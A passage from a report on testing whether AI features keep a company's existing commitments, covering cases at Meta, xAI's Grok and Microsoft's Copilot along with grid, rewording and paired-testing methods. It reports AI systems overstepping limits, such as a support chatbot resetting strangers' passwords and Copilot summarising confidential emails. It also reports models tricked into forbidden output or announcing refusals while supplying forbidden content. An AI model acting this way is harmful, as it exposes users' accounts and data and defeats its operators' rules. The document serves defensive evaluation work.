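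Such a review needs to catch failures like the one at Instagram in 2026, when hackers found that they could ask Meta's AI support chatbot to reset the password of someone else's account. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal documents, that they breached about 20,000 accounts. An ordinary reset sends a link to an email address or phone number already on the account, so the chatbot was a clear regression in account security.

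Meta said that some internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame. That may be true, but the chatbot still let strangers bypass a basic protection. In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely links the failure to layoffs and reassignments in which some teams lost engineers with critical knowledge. The link is plausible but unproven. Meta made the layoffs on 20 May, and hackers were already using the flaw that month, so the faulty code may predate the layoffs.

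### Changing the rules with one sentence

When a program is updated, a second engineer normally reads the change, automated tests check for errors, and the company may release the new version to a small share of users first. A mistake often causes a crash or a failed test.

A system prompt is text, so a company can store it as a setting and replace it in seconds without releasing a new version of the program. An edit rarely causes a crash, and ordinary software tests check whether the program runs, not which requests the model will refuse.

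An image editor's prompt might include an instruction to refuse edits that expose more of a real person's body. After complaints from clothing shops, an employee adds, "Fashion edits are fine." The model might now obey a request to put a stranger in a bikini "for a fashion shoot". The company's written policy hasn't changed, and the added sentence looks harmless to a colleague who reads it quickly.

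In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee from OpenAI who, he said, had added it without asking anyone and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

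The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that reviewers reportedly missed the edit before a larger update went live. Both accounts could be true if the employee asked nobody and a later reviewer overlooked the line. Either way, one employee could change how Grok treated its sources for all its users.

It happened again three months later, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" and circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. xAI had a review process by then, but at least one employee could bypass it. The company did not disclose who made the change, so outsiders have only its account of how this happened.

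xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, Newsday reports. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, argues that companies should also disclose when they adjust a model's behaviour by hand and keep audit trails of its outputs. Publishing prompts helps outsiders find a bad instruction, but often only after it has taken effect. The line telling Grok that "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean underage was public too, and that did not prevent the January scandal.

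### Products built on another company's model

When a company builds a feature on another company's model, the supplier knows more about the model, but the company running the product knows its users and existing rules. A joint review can combine this knowledge. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or their use in another product, according to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023).

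In 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India. It did so without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in these tests, then confirmed it after the magazine published its story. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes the test as unapproved.

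Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had used the review process for GPT-4. That could still be true if the board reviewed the model after the Indian test or before another release. But a review board offers limited protection if a partner can reach real users without going through it.

OpenAI warned Microsoft against adding GPT-4 to Bing too quickly, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Lokmat Times, also citing the Journal, reports that most teams at Microsoft could not inspect the model's code or weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Engineers without that access may struggle to explain a failure or repair it inside the model, but the teams could still test the model's answers, which is usually enough to detect a failure.

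A company's protections can also fail to carry over when it licenses its model to others. Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB files class action obo minor victims* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that xAI licensed Grok to other apps, whose customers used it to produce child abuse material. The law firm represents the plaintiffs, so this is one side's account. If it is correct, a block on Grok's account on X would not have protected children whose pictures people edited through those apps.

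### Choice, oversight, fault or vague rule

These organizational problems don't show whether a company let a protection lapse on purpose. The table gives the explanation that best fits each of six failures.

| Failure | Best explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's edits of real people | Choice to accept a known risk | Repeated warnings before launch |
| Meta's chatbot rules on romantic talk with children | Deliberate choice | Written standards approved by legal, policy and engineering staff |
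| Missed complaints about Bing's chatbot | Honest oversight | Parakhin's admission that his team missed cases |
| Copilot's summaries of confidential emails | Ordinary software fault | A code error in two mail folders |
| Instagram's password resets | Ordinary software fault | Meta's account of failed checks |
| Google's misleading health summaries | Rule too vague to carry over | Google's statement that "some" feature policies apply |

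The last row is the least certain, because Google's staff may have clearer internal rules than the public can see. The two software faults could also have organizational causes. A coding error explains why Copilot read the emails, but not why nobody at Microsoft caught the error before customers did.

The Grok case is the most disputed. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that one former employee told The Verge that Musk wanted a less restricted model and regarded safety measures as censorship. Documents support part of this account. xAI asked staff to sign a waiver about working with sexual content, and Siddiqui and colleagues report that the company dropped its earlier advice to skip such material when reviewing Grok's outputs.

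A lawsuit by the former xAI engineer Devin Kim complicates this account. *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (The Star, 2026) reports Kim's allegation that co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed safety concerns and did not follow Musk's safety directives. *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ba led research and safety at xAI until February 2026. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to xAI's leaders. Kim's reported concerns were about racial bias and weapons, so his case is weak evidence about image editing. Neither xAI nor Ba had responded when The Star's story appeared.

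Knobloch reports in *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated* that X called the images "isolated cases" and blamed a failure of its safeguards, which it said it had fixed. The word "isolated" is hard to defend when there were millions of images.

xAI appears to have chosen to allow more sexual content involving adults, and it certainly chose to give everyone on X an image editor. There is no good evidence that anyone wanted Grok to sexualise children. But X's safety teams had warned that AI tools could produce such images, so management seems to have accepted a known risk, which is worse than an honest oversight.

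### The case for limited launches

Companies have a reasonable argument for trying features on real users. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a review of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding one. A trial with a million conversations would produce about ten such answers. Users also try things that reviewers wouldn't think of. Microsoft told Semafor that its early tests in India helped shape the later version of Bing.

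Delay can also hurt people. Meta said its automated support had increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. Isaac and Tan report that, according to internal documents, Meta paused one experiment with a password chat after the Instagram attacks but left its other AI products on. Turning off every support chatbot would have left some people locked out of their accounts.

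A limited launch works only if the company keeps it small, reads the complaints and stops when something goes wrong. Microsoft's trial in India produced useful complaints, but the responsible team missed them. Participants should also know they are in a trial, and Bing's users in India reportedly did not know they were trying GPT-4. Mims (2023) made a broader version of this objection in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, when chatbots first spread. Even a user's consent would not have been enough for Grok's editor, because the person in the photo was often someone else.

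The December launch of that editor was not limited. X's safety teams had already described the danger, so xAI did not need millions of users to discover it.

Live trials are most useful for finding harms that nobody has thought of. A company already knows its inherited commitments, so it can check many of them before the public sees the feature. Before 34,000 accounts were affected, a Meta employee with two test accounts could have checked whether a stranger could reset someone else's password.

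## Turning existing commitments into tests

Before launch, staff list the product's existing commitments and give each one an owner and an enforcement point. They rewrite each commitment as a statement that a test can prove false, write test cases for it and run them on every product surface. The company compares the results with a release threshold and repeats the tests whenever the model, its prompt or the search index changes.

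Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a similar routine for companies that depend on another firm's model. A company writes "production contracts", which are explicit rules with measurable limits, and tests each area of risk separately. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any update that fails to meet a limit. Their examples come from software that writes code, but the method also suits commitments a company made before it added generative AI to its product.

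### From a promise to a statement that can fail

Commitments are scattered across a company. Published rules are on help pages, customer settings are in control panels, court orders and removal decisions are with the lawyers, and undertakings to regulators may be in a letter that no engineer has read. The table shows how a company might write up one commitment of each kind, plus a user's setting.

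| Commitment | Owner | Enforcement point | Statement that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer setting: no AI processing of "Confidential" email | Data protection lead | Before the model receives any text | No text from a "Confidential" email reaches the model |
| Removal decision: a page delisted for a person's name | Head of legal removals | After retrieval | A search for the name never produces a summary that uses the page |
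| Published rule: no snippet contradicts medical consensus | Head of search quality | Finished answer | Summaries contradict consensus no more often than snippets did for the same searches |
| Undertaking to a regulator: review reported posts within 24 hours | Head of moderation | Report queue | Staff review reported AI replies within 24 hours |
| User setting: Anna has blocked Ben | Head of user safety | Before retrieval | No answer shown to Ben uses Anna's posts |

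The owner should be one named person with the authority to change or stop the new feature. Otherwise, staff may not know whom to contact when a test fails, just as safety staff at X struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their warnings.

"The assistant respects confidentiality" is too vague to test, because two people could read the same answer and disagree about whether it passes. A testable commitment specifies the material, the user, the product surface and the forbidden result. If the product takes time to act, such as when removing a deleted post from stored summaries, the commitment also needs a time limit.

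Writing the statement can also expose a decision that nobody has made. An engineer can't write a test for Google's statement that AI Overviews follow "some" feature policies, so before launch the owner would have to decide which policies apply.

### A test grid for one label

A grid lists every combination of conditions under which a rule should hold. For a "Confidential" label on email, a tester might choose these values:

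| Condition | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Label state | "Confidential", "General", no label | 3 |
| Mail folder | Inbox, Sent Items, Drafts, Archive, Deleted Items | 5 |
| Surface | Chat, Outlook's summary button, Teams, Word | 4 |
| Action | Summarise the message, answer a question about it | 2 |

This gives 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 cells. The 40 cells with a "Confidential" message should all produce a block, and the other 80 should produce a normal answer.

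The tester needs only 15 messages, one for each label state in each folder. Each message contains an invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as "Project Heron will cost £412,350". The tester asks about Project Heron on every surface, and a simple program searches the answers for the number.

One of the 120 cells covers a chat query about a "Confidential" message in Sent Items. Copilot failed in this cell in January 2026. If the fault affected both actions in chat, and only in Sent Items and Drafts, four cells would have failed and 116 would have passed. A manager who saw only the 96.7% pass rate might have approved the release. A report by folder would have shown that every chat query about a labelled message in those two folders had failed.

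Office 365 for IT Pros, the site that tested the Copilot repair, holds that leaks from Drafts still matter, even though nobody else has seen those messages, because "a policy is a policy". A tester should likewise leave out a folder only if the written rule excludes it.

Testing two message ages would double this grid to 240 cells, and testing ten languages as well would increase it to 2,400. Testers can save time by choosing cells that cover every pair of values at least once, which takes as few as 20 cells in the original grid. That selection would include a "Confidential" message in Sent Items, but testers might query it only through Teams and miss a fault in chat. Running every cell is safer, and the original grid is small enough to allow it, with only 120.

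### The same request in other words

The grid varies where a message is and how a user reaches it, but not how the user makes the request. A rewording test sends the same request in other words, languages or formats and requires the same decision each time. If a search for "normal range for liver blood tests" triggers a warning, "lft values", the same question in Spanish and a photo of the question should trigger it too.

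Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to each question, only how the answers should relate to each other. One such relation can produce thousands of tests without hand labelling.

Terragni's group ran about 560,000 of these tests on three older language models. The models failed 18% on average, and up to 80% on the hardest relation. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. In other cases the rewording had changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable. A company should therefore have people check a sample of failures before it reports a failure rate.

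Testers also need a way to produce the rewordings, and a chatbot might refuse to paraphrase harmful requests. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) instead uses machine translation to turn each request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again. Software flags versions that have barely changed or may have drifted too far from the original, and a model checks that the intent is the same. Every system under test then gets the same set of wordings.

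Rewording tests are especially useful for comparing two versions of a product. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) gives the example of a spam filter that catches "Win a free iPhone now" but, after an update, misses "Win a free smartphone now". The paper's tool uses only messages that both versions classify correctly, then measures how often a small edit changes each version's decision.

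In one comparison, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of cases in which extra spaces made no difference fell from 69% to 45%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have missed that loss. These were small classifiers of an older type, so current models may not lose as much, but a rise in average accuracy could still hide the same kind of loss.

Some small changes should alter the decision. If the tester removes the "Confidential" label and leaves the message unchanged, the assistant should answer. *AdaGuard* (2026) builds some test cases by changing the policy while keeping the conversation fixed, and others by changing the facts while keeping the policy fixed. These cases catch a system whose decisions are consistent only because it ignores the rule.

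### Comparing the old path with the new one

A paired test sends the same case through the old path and the new one. Suppose a search engine selects 1,000 pages that it has delisted from searches for a particular person's name, and runs the relevant name search for each page. The old path passes if the list of links omits the page, and the new path passes if the AI summary uses nothing from it. The old path passes 980 cases. The new path fails 18 of those but passes 6 of the 20 that the old path failed.

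| | New path passes | New path fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old path passes | 962 | 18 |
| Old path fails | 6 | 14 |

Compliance falls by 1.2 points, from 98.0% to 96.8%, but 1.8% of the cases that used to pass now fail. In each of these 18 regressions, a person's delisting no longer works.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that a model got right before an update and gets wrong after it. The study looked for warning signs of these flips in multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tasks, and found no sign that worked universally. Testers therefore can't rely on predicting which old cases will break, and should rerun the whole set.

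McNemar's test checks whether the difference between 18 regressions and 6 repairs could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 976 cases in which the two paths agree. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

If the new path were as likely to repair a case as to break one, a value of 6.0 or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the decline is probably real. A standard comparison that treated the two pass rates as results from separate groups of 1,000 cases would give a probability of about 9%, and many researchers would then dismiss the decline as chance. Pairing gives a clearer answer because both paths are tested on the same easy and difficult cases.

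*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact version of the test that looks only for a decline. For this example, it gives a probability of 1.1%, the chance of getting at least 18 heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin.

Some of a language model's scores also flip when nobody has changed the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model on the same questions twice, 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or software, which in theory should have had no effect, raised this to as much as 2.8%. The flips went in both directions about equally, so McNemar's test did not falsely indicate a decline.

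But the test only shows whether the new path is worse on balance. If it had broken 18 cases and repaired 18 others, the statistic would be zero and compliance would still be 98.0%, even though 18 people would have lost a protection they had before. Someone should read every regression regardless of the test result.

For the same reason, a company should be careful about shrinking its test set. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose scores rarely flip, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half. The smaller set missed 356 of the 2,472 flips that appeared when they tested a compressed model. Missing that many may be acceptable when judging a model's general quality, but it is less acceptable when each case tests a promise the company has made to someone.

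### How much a clean result proves

Suppose engineers repair the new path and it then passes every case. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 |
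| 1,000 | About 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A company needs about 30,000 such trials to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Even then, a service that gets ten million relevant requests a day could fail on up to 1,000 of them.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety tests. A model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 73% chance of a perfect score on a 313-prompt test. A perfect score on the largest test reviewed, which had 2,100 prompts, would only show that the rate of harmful responses is probably below 0.14%.

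The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Asking one question 30,000 times provides little evidence about other questions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. It also points out that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't give the number of trials or explain its rounding.

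The tester chose the 120 cells in the grid instead of drawing them at random from users' requests, so a perfect score is not evidence that the failure rate is below 3/120, or 2.5%. The grid shows whether the rule works in each place, but estimating how often it fails in ordinary use takes a large random sample. Neither method covers an attacker who tries hundreds of wordings to find one that gets past the rule.

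Testers should also run each case more than once. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of a small model with the majority result of 20 runs and found 92.5% agreement. Using three runs raised agreement to 95%. But a majority result is the wrong standard for testing whether an assistant keeps information confidential. An assistant that reveals a confidential figure in one of every 20 attempts would pass by majority, and three runs would have only a 14% chance of catching the leak. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found occasional failures in every model it tested, even when the prompt and settings stayed the same.

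### Rules that need a block outside the model

A written instruction makes a model less likely to break a rule but doesn't guarantee compliance. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which testers told several models never to output a certain phrase, then tried to trick them into it. The larger of OpenAI's two general-purpose open models withheld the phrase about 91% of the time. The smaller one did so 66% to 79% of the time, depending on which kind of message contained the instruction. Newer models may resist better, but a company that has promised never to process a file needs a more reliable safeguard than an instruction.

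For such promises, ordinary software should remove the material before the model receives it, because an assistant can't repeat an email that never entered its prompt. This works well when software can identify the material exactly, for example by a label, a delisted address, a blocked account or the hash of a known illegal image. It works less well for a court order against repeating a false claim, because a model can reword the claim. The company then has to check the finished answer, and that check will sometimes be wrong.

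*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) separates the layer that enforces an organisation's rules from the layer that runs the model and from the surrounding application, with separate tests for each. A test of a block outside the model should examine the model's input as well as its output, because only a record of the input can show whether the block worked. If an answer about Project Heron omits the £412,350, the block may have worked, or the model may have received the email and happened to leave out the number.

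Such a block still needs to be tested in every cell of the grid, because the Copilot rule that failed was also a block of this kind. It doesn't need 30,000 trials per cell, because ordinary code normally gives the same result under the same conditions.

### Who decides whether an answer passes

A program can search an answer for a number, but it can't easily check a rule that health summaries must not contradict medical consensus. For rules like this, a person or another model has to compare the answer with the written policy.

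People understand context, but they are slow and often disagree. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual set of safety tests, annotators judged whether each text broke a rule they were shown. Their individual decisions matched the official labels 81.6% of the time, though some texts were deliberately borderline. Two people can score each case separately, and a third can settle disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the rule probably needs clearer wording.

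Models can score thousands of answers in the time a person needs to score a few, but scores also differ from one model to another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the texts in one safety dataset.

Many models built for this job can't apply a company's own rules. *RePolicy* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and several others use fixed categories of harm, while DynaGuard and Granite Guardian accept rules that the user supplies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a written policy, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write one. The company can also add past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models ten labelled examples for each type of forbidden post and ten permitted posts for contrast.

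A model that receives a policy may still not apply it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took cases that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and had models judge the cases again. The correct verdict was now "safe", but DynaGuard, a model built for custom rules, switched to it in only 36% of the cases. A small general-purpose model switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned before answering.

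DynaGuard seems to have classified many of these cases by general harmfulness. This is a serious weakness for testing older commitments, because the material is often harmless in itself. A report of a 2008 bankruptcy or an email about closing an office would not trigger a general safety filter, and it breaks a rule only because of a delisting or a label.

The wording of the policy also affects the verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote policies without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when they repeated the same prompt. For three of the four models in the main experiment, moving the exceptions to the top of the policy had the largest effect. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond those from repeating the prompt. A company should therefore use a strong model as the judge,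 and keep both the judge and its policy text the same for the old path and the new one. Otherwise it may mistake a change in scoring for a change in the product.

A company can also correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model scores 1,000 answers and passes 950. People check a separate sample and find that the model correctly passes 96% of acceptable answers and correctly fails 80% of violations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give this formula for the true pass rate:

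(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.75 / 0.76 ≈ 98.7%

So about 13 of the 1,000 answers broke the rule, although the model flagged 50. It caught roughly 10 of the 13 and wrongly flagged about 40 good answers. People can read all 50 flagged answers in an afternoon, but the remaining 3 violations are among the 950 that passed. The corrected rate is also uncertain unless people check a large sample. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it took about 200 checked answers to narrow the range to 10 points, and that range is still far too wide for a threshold of 99%.

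### Testing for too much blocking

An assistant that refuses every request would pass the 40 cells in the grid that require a block and fail the other 80. The grid needs those 80 because without them, engineers could improve their scores by making the assistant refuse more requests, even if that made the product useless.

The most informative test cases come close to breaking the rule but don't break it. For the label, this might be an unlabelled email about the same project. For a court order like the one in Munich, it would be an accurate warning about the dishonest company that the model confused with the publisher. For a medical forum, it could be a moderator's comment that quotes dangerous advice to warn people against it.

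Model judges have trouble with cases like the last one. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave models one narrow rule at a time. When the rule concerned offensive language, the models often flagged words that someone had only quoted or used as a joke. The same models missed cases that contained no obviously offensive words when the rule concerned harmful intent or practical instructions.

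*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image filters by showing a filter the same picture under two policies, one that allows the picture and one that forbids it. The filter gets credit only if both answers are right, so it can't score well by always blocking or always allowing. A company could score its label tests the same way, by counting a message as a pass only if the assistant withholds the labelled version and summarises the unlabelled one.

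### Thresholds and repeat runs

The company should set its release threshold before it sees the results, because a manager with a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever the test found. In an example from Chishti and colleagues, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its tests on complex database work, follow the required format every time and have no security violations. Keeping the three results separate prevents a high score on database work from offsetting a security violation.

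Older commitments need different thresholds too. For a label, a delisting or a court order, any confirmed failure should stop the release. A rule that the old product did not always meet, such as the ban on snippets that contradict medical consensus, could have a limit based on the old failure rate. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Researchers don't yet have an agreed method for balancing the false alarms caused by a strict limit against the regressions missed by a loose one.

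A passing test result also goes out of date. Zhou points out that a new model, a revised prompt, a different retrieval method or updated documents can each change an assistant's behaviour, even if nobody touches the product's code. When the model belongs to a supplier, the company may not know that it has changed. Chishti and colleagues saw one model write a database function that passed every test, then fail a test of the same function the next day. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts, and ordinary randomness could also explain the change.

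Running every test after every edit may be too slow. Hossain and colleagues suggest checking each proposed change quickly on a small sample, then running the full set before release. They keep the test cases fixed so that any difference in results must come from the model, and they store the accepted version's results for the next comparison.

Comparing each version only with the last one can miss a gradual decline. If compliance falls by 0.3 points in each of five updates, each drop may look like noise, but the product ends up 1.5 points worse. The company should also keep the results from before it added the AI feature and compare every new version with those.

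Potapov advises companies to involve lawyers before they test protections against child abuse material, and to design the tests so that nobody deliberately generates or seeks such material. For example, engineers can test an upload scan by adding the hash of a harmless picture to a test database and checking whether every surface blocks that picture.

### Staged release, the off switch and repairs

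Even a good set of tests will miss some failures, so the company should release the feature to a small share of users first. The rarer the failure the company wants to detect, the more requests each stage should include. If a feature fails once in 10,000 requests, a stage with 5,000 requests has a 39% chance of producing a failure, while one with 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Staff should check a random sample of answers as well as read complaints.

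Test accounts can keep running the grid in the live product, for example every night, to catch faults that appear only on some servers or after an unannounced update. When Microsoft repaired Copilot, the fix reached some customers before others, so passing the test in one company's system did not prove that the rule worked in another's.

The company also needs an off switch that works separately for each surface. Staff should know in advance who may use it and what will trigger it, such as one confirmed leak of a labelled email. They should practise using it before launch and time how long it takes. Hiding a button may leave the feature available through the mobile app or a programming interface, and stored summaries or images may stay online after the model stops making new ones. The non-AI version must also keep working, or switching off the summary could leave users with nothing.

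Rolling back to an earlier version is sometimes harder than switching the feature off. The supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and the old prompt may not suit the new one. The company should therefore test the combination of prompt and model it plans to return to, rather than assume it still behaves as it did before.

Terragni notes that a failure in ordinary software can usually be traced to a particular piece of code, while the cause of a model's failure may lie in billions of learned numbers. Engineers often respond by changing the prompt or adding a filter, but either can break something else, so each repair needs its own tests. Engineers should rerun the case that failed, then reworded versions of it, then the same case everywhere else the model is available. Google's first removal of its liver summaries would have failed the rewording test, and X's first restrictions on Grok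 would have failed on the standalone app. Engineers should then run the full test set, including the cases that ought to work, and permanently add the new failure to it.

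## What tests and outside audits have found

Most public evidence on whether AI features follow existing rules comes from academics and campaign groups, who can't see companies' internal tests. Academics often test models in fictional organisations, where they control the rules and can repeat the questions. Campaign groups usually test finished products, often by posing as teenagers.

### Permitted and forbidden requests

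Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether chatbots follow an organisation's own rules. They invented eight organisations, including a carmaker, a bank and a healthcare provider, and listed what each organisation's chatbot was and wasn't allowed to do. The healthcare chatbot was allowed to give clinic locations but not to diagnose anyone or recommend a dose. They put these rules in the system prompt and tested seven models on 5,920 questions. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 95% of the time.

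| Kind of request | Correct responses across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Plainly permitted | 97.5% to 99.8% |
| Permitted, but similar to a forbidden request | 80% to 97% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13% to 40% |
| Forbidden and disguised | 3% to 20% |

The models usually gave permitted help but rarely refused forbidden requests. An extra instruction to refuse immediately made almost no difference. When the commercial models failed on a disguised request, they most often announced a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content.

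The scoring probably makes the models look worse than they were. A chatbot handled a forbidden request correctly only if it declined to give a substantive answer. If a customer asked the carmaker's chatbot to compare a car with a rival's and it described only the carmaker's car, it would apparently fail, even though it had kept the rule against discussing competitors. GPT-5 scored lowest on both kinds of forbidden request, but the researchers ran it at its minimal reasoning setting, which may have hurt its results.

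Training helped more than instructions did. The researchers trained models on seven of the industries and tested them on the eighth, telecoms. The models correctly refused about 60% of disguised requests in telecoms, up from 0%.

### Newer models and combined rules

Newer models seem to handle one rule at a time quite well, but they still have trouble when a request involves several. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer with diabetes who asks a food company's chatbot about lunch. One rule permits product descriptions and another forbids personal medical advice, so the chatbot should describe the lunches and leave out the advice.

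The researchers wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies and split each into simpler requests that each tested a single rule. Five models made errors on 2% to 4% of the simple requests but on 16% to 49% of the combined ones. Of the nine models in the study, GPT-5.5 did best on the combined requests, with errors on 16%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors on 27% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 49%.

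These rates don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to expose failures. In a smaller trial, when they used a simpler method to write requests from the same rules, the error rate was 4% instead of 32%. But the model that judged the answers missed about 30% of the errors people found, so the true rates on these requests may be higher.

Liu and colleagues also tried 30 requests on each of three live chatbots run by the American cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. The chatbots got 44 of the 90 wrong. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations, nearly half involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely as the rest to contain an error.

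Better models probably explain part of the difference between the low error rates for single rules and the results in *Compass*. The scoring also differs, because Liu and colleagues accepted a partial answer when the rules allowed one.

Companies may also use a model to check conversations against their rules. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten general-purpose models and five specialised safety models to name every rule a conversation had broken. The benchmark contains 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies that average about 20 rules each. GPT-5.5, the best model, named exactly the right set in 54% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and to 13% when the policy also used invented concepts.

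Under this scoring, a model that finds four of five broken rules gets no credit. If a model judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole set right in 54% of cases. So GPT-5.5 could be quite accurate on individual rules and still be too unreliable for a company that needs a complete list of violations.

A second model can help an assistant follow the rules. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a checker that reads the conversation, compares it with the company's policy and tells the assistant what to correct. The tests covered one industry, using simulated airline bookings, and counted a task as a success only if the assistant completed it correctly in all four attempts. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

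Stronger models have therefore narrowed the gap but not closed it. These studies date from June 2026 or earlier, so models released since may do better.

### Rules the model can't see

A better model doesn't help much if it never receives the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to share a folder of welcome documents with a new engineer. The personnel department has temporarily put a confidential staffing document in the folder, but nothing in the document's name or location shows that it is confidential, so the assistant shares it along with the rest.

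The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 cases of this kind and reviewed every result by hand. Each model broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of those cases. The models also made mistakes in 2 to 8 of 60 harmless cases.

Wu and Gong then built a checker that could look up who was allowed to see each document. It classified 93% of the models' actions correctly, compared with 69% for a filter that examined only the text. They also designed the test, and the checker had complete records of an invented company. Real records often have gaps, so a similar checker would probably do worse in practice. Even so, the result supports enforcing access rules outside the model.

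### Differences between a model and a finished product

Academics usually send their questions through an API, a programming interface that gives fairly direct access to a model. A chatbot adds its own instructions, filters and search tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same questions through the API and the chat interface for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chat interfaces scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

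The researchers turned off personalisation, submitted each pair of questions within seconds and repeated every question five times. They couldn't confirm that the chat interfaces and the API used exactly the same model, because the companies don't generally disclose this. Copying the chat interfaces' known settings into the API didn't reliably remove the difference.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API on 401 questions about bias and safety. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points. Asking each question three times produced different answers for up to 21% of them, depending on the setting.

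Only six of the 4,812 responses were refusals. They involved four questions, three of which were refused in just one of three attempts. The researchers argue that a safeguard is useless if someone can bypass it by asking again. That concern is reasonable, but six refusals are too few to show which route is safer, and the model was supposed to answer these multiple-choice questions.

### Grok on its app, its website and X

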